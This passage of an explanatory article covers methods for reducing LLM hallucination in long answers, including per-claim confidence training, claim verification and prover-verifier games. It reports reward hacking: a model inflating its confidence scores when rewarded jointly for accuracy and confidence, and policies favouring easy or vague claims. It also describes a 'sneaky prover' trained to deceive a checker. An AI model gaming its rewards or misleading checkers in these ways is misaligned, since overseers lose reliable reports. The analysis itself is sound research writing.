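| 0% | 0 | +0.60 | Guess |
| 50% | 1 | +0.20 | Guess |
| 75% | 3 | −0.60 | "I don't know" |
| 90% | 9 | −3.00 | "I don't know" |

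(The paper prints a penalty of 2 for a 75% threshold, but its formula gives 3.) Some school exams have used similar penalties for years, as did earlier versions of the American SAT. Without a stated threshold, a model has no standard for how cautious to be. If it answers only when it is 90% sure, it will be too cautious for a test that rewards every guess.

The rule only works if the model can estimate its chance of being right reasonably well. There is some evidence that models do worst on real but obscure subjects, like the chemist. In a separate test with short questions, Fan and colleagues asked about artworks and papers that were either invented or real but obscure. Models were more likely to decline questions about the invented ones and to answer questions about the obscure ones wrongly. Fan and colleagues suggest that the training text contains just enough about an obscure subject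 to make a guess seem worthwhile.

Refusing to write a biography also withholds facts the model could state correctly. The model may be able to name the chemist's university but not her first employer, and the reader would still want the university. The all-or-nothing reward described earlier trained a policy to refuse short questions, but a long text requires a separate decision about each claim.

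### A confidence for every claim

Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, train a model to make that decision. Their method, CURE, has the model reason about the question and then list its claims, each with a confidence between 0 and 1. A prompt turns the claims with a confidence of at least 0.8 into the final text, which shows the confidence next to each claim. Training has four steps:

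1. The model learns the format from examples. VeriScore checks the claims in these examples, and a larger model corrects the stated confidences to match.
2. Reinforcement learning rewards claims that are relevant, possible to check and consistent with the reasoning.
3. Direct preference optimization (DPO) teaches confidence. Both outputs in a pair make the same claims, but the preferred one has the corrected confidences.
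4. GRPO rewards true claims. The update leaves out the tokens that express confidence, so the model can't unlearn the third step.

The reward in the last step is

(z₁ − ε) + (z₂ − ε) + … + (zₙ − ε)

where z is 1 if VeriScore supports a claim and 0 if it doesn't, and ε is a fixed charge per claim. An output that breaks the rules on format, relevance, verifiability or consistency gets −1 instead. Liu and Wang set ε to 0.6, so a supported claim earns 0.4 and an unsupported one loses 0.6. This is Kalai and colleagues' rule with a required confidence of 60%, multiplied by 0.4.

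The sum treats length more sensibly than factual precision does. The chemist's biography, with 16 true claims and four false ones, scores 16 × 0.4 − 4 × 0.6 = 4.0. Cutting the four false claims raises the score to 6.4, while keeping only four true claims lowers it to 1.6. With ε = 1, true claims would add nothing and each false claim would subtract a point, so the policy would maximize its reward by saying as little as the format allows. Liu and Wang found that this setting made the model too conservative.

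The table shows the share of claims that VeriScore supported, for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. FactBench is a collection of questions that tend to produce hallucinations.

| Training | FactBench | LongFact | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues | 77.1% | 79.4% | 47.1% |
| CURE, first two steps | 78.1% | 83.7% | 49.2% |
| CURE, with confidence training | 82.5% | 89.8% | 64.7% |
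| CURE, all four steps | 84.4% | 90.2% | 65.9% |

For biographies, nearly all the gain came from the confidence training, before the model had received any reward for true claims. You would expect this if filtering is the main benefit, because a threshold of 0.8 is useless until the confidences reflect how likely the claims are to be true. The comparison with the first row isn't quite even, because CURE lists its own claims, while a separate program extracts the claims from ordinary text. A model that divides its own text into claims has some influence on its score.

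The confidences are still rough. On biographies, a supported claim had a higher confidence than an unsupported one about 68% of the time (chance is 50%). The untrained model's token probabilities ranked the supported claim higher slightly more often, at 69%. VeriScore found no support for about a third of the claims that passed the 0.8 threshold. Some of these were probably true, given how many supported claims it rejected in the hand check by Amatya and colleagues. If the same shares of its labels were wrong here, about 76% of the claims that passed would be supported.

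The training uses separate steps because combining them failed. When Liu and Wang rewarded correctness and accurate confidence together, about 95% of the confidence scores were above 0.9. As the model's claims improved, the easiest way to earn the confidence reward was to give every claim high confidence. Factual accuracy barely fell, at 83.9% on FactBench, so a developer who looked only at accuracy wouldn't have noticed that the confidence scores had become useless.

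Luo and colleagues get a similar result without a reward. They let a model reason and answer, then use VeriScore to check each reasoning step and label it reliable or unreliable. GPT-5 edits the answer so that it relies only on the reliable steps and adds nothing new. In a sample of 1,000 answers, this editing raised the average factual score from 67.8% to 79.8%. The model then trains on the labeled reasoning and edited answers, so that it learns to label its own reasoning and answer accordingly. Smaller models can then learn further from a larger model trained the same way.

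This raised Llama-3.1-8B's average F1@K score from 61.5 to 71.8, compared with about 68 for either of the two rewards. The rewards had barely changed Qwen3-8B's score, but the additional training raised it from 65.6 to 70.6. A baseline that refused whole questions scored only 24.2 for Llama, because it also discarded what the model knew.

The labels seem to matter. The model wrote longer answers when the researchers changed some labels from unreliable to reliable, and shorter answers when they did the reverse. Training on the edited answers without the labels also lowered scores on nearly every test.

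Training a model to leave out claims it is unsure of helps much less than letting it look them up, though. On biographies, the first stage of this training raised Qwen3-8B's score from 39.9 to 49.7, while giving the untrained model documents to consult raised it to 84.4. Combining the documents with the first stage and the additional training brought the score to 88.2. A developer who can afford search should probably start with it and use confidence training for claims that search doesn't settle.

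### Explanations a weaker checker can follow

Citations and confidences help with separate facts, but some claims, such as why the chemist's discovery mattered, rest on an argument. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), researchers at OpenAI trained a model to write arguments that a weaker one can check. A small verifier learns to predict whether a solution to a school mathematics problem is correct. A helpful prover earns rewards for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and a sneaky prover for wrong ones that convince it. The verifier then trains on the new solutions from both, and the process repeats.

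Over these rounds the verifier became harder to fool. People given little time also became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions and worse at judging the sneaky prover's, although no person had taken part in the training. Training for correctness alone had made solutions harder for people to check, much as in Wen and colleagues' control experiment. But the model trained to write checkable solutions solved fewer problems than one trained only to be correct.

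The game resembles RLAC, but it trains the attacker to write false claims instead of finding them. In a biography, a sneaky prover might invent a prize and cite a real page that almost supports it, and a citation checker needs to practise on such examples. But the mathematics version gets its labels from an answer key, which biographies don't have, so someone would have to establish which claims are true before the verifier could learn anything. If a false claim were labeled true, the verifier would learn to accept others like it.

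### Easy trivia and important claims

Rewarding checkability could push a policy toward claims that are easy to check and away from ones that matter. Under CURE's reward, if a checker never accepts a false claim but confirms a true one only with probability a, a claim that is true with probability p earns p × a − ε on average. If two claims are equally likely to be true, the one that is easier to confirm therefore earns more. The probabilities in this table are invented.

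| Claim | Chance it is true | Chance the checker confirms it if true | Average reward (ε = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Durham is in England" | 100% | 100% | +0.40 |
| She studied at Durham | 95% | 95% | +0.30 |
| A rival laboratory had rejected her method | 90% | 50% | −0.15 |

Including the third claim lowers the policy's expected reward, even though the claim might be the most interesting in the biography and the policy assigns it a fairly high probability of being true. At this ε, any claim that the checker confirms less than 60% of the time lowers expected reward, even if it is certainly true.

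Liu and Wang added the relevance requirement because a model could otherwise earn reward for true statements that don't answer the question. The policy can still make a claim safer by making it vaguer. In one of the worked examples that teach the format, about the 1886 Haymarket Riot in Chicago, the claim that police killed two demonstrators the day before the riot gets a confidence of 0.4, and the claim that they killed "several" gets 0.95. Only the second claim appears in the final answer. The vaguer wording is honest here because the sources disagree, but a policy that treated every date and number this way would score well and give readers little information.

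However, Liu and Wang report that recall stayed close to the untrained model's on FactRBench, which has a reference list of facts for each question. Recall should have fallen if CURE had mostly swapped relevant facts for trivia. Luo and colleagues' Qwen models wrote answers 56% to 63% shorter, yet their F1@K scores rose, so much of what they cut must have been unsupported or padding. But F1@K counts a trivial fact as much as an important one, and a reference list tends to contain facts that are easy to look up.

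Neither study separates important claims by how hard they are to check, so the question is still open. A developer could test it by marking the important facts on a reference list, recording how long each takes to confirm, and comparing recall for the quick and slow ones before and after training. If only the slow ones disappear, the developer could lower ε for important claims, or let the policy keep them without penalty if it labels them as claims it found no source for. But a policy could also put that label on claims it made up.

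### Documents that come with their own checks

In *LLM verification*, the economist Tom Cunningham (2025) predicts that people will attach LLM checks to what they publish. A document would open with a short checklist: the factual claims are accurate, the argument is consistent, the central idea is new, and the writing is readable. Claude, Gemini and GPT would each mark every item. He notes that mathematicians already do something like this with proof checkers, and programmers with tests. He also suggests asking a model for both an answer and a way to verify it.

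Cunningham expects credentials to matter less if language models make the quality of a text easy to observe. He argues that readers judge a text by a mixture of quality and polish, and that models have made polish easy to produce. If that were their only effect, readers would rely on the author's reputation instead. But an unknown author can show that the work is good if models also make quality easy to observe.

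The models' verdicts are more convincing on consistency and readability, which a model can judge from the text, than on facts. A tick next to "factual claims are accurate" combines 20 verdicts into one, and all three models may accept the same invented award. A list of claims with a quoted passage for each would be longer but far more useful, because the reader could check any claim.

An author who can see the results of a check can keep rewriting until the document passes, which is a manual form of reward hacking. If a flawed document has a 20% chance of passing and each rewrite gets an independent try, there is a 67% chance that at least one of five versions passes, even if none is more accurate than the first. Readers who care about the result would have to rerun the check themselves, preferably with a model the author didn't use.
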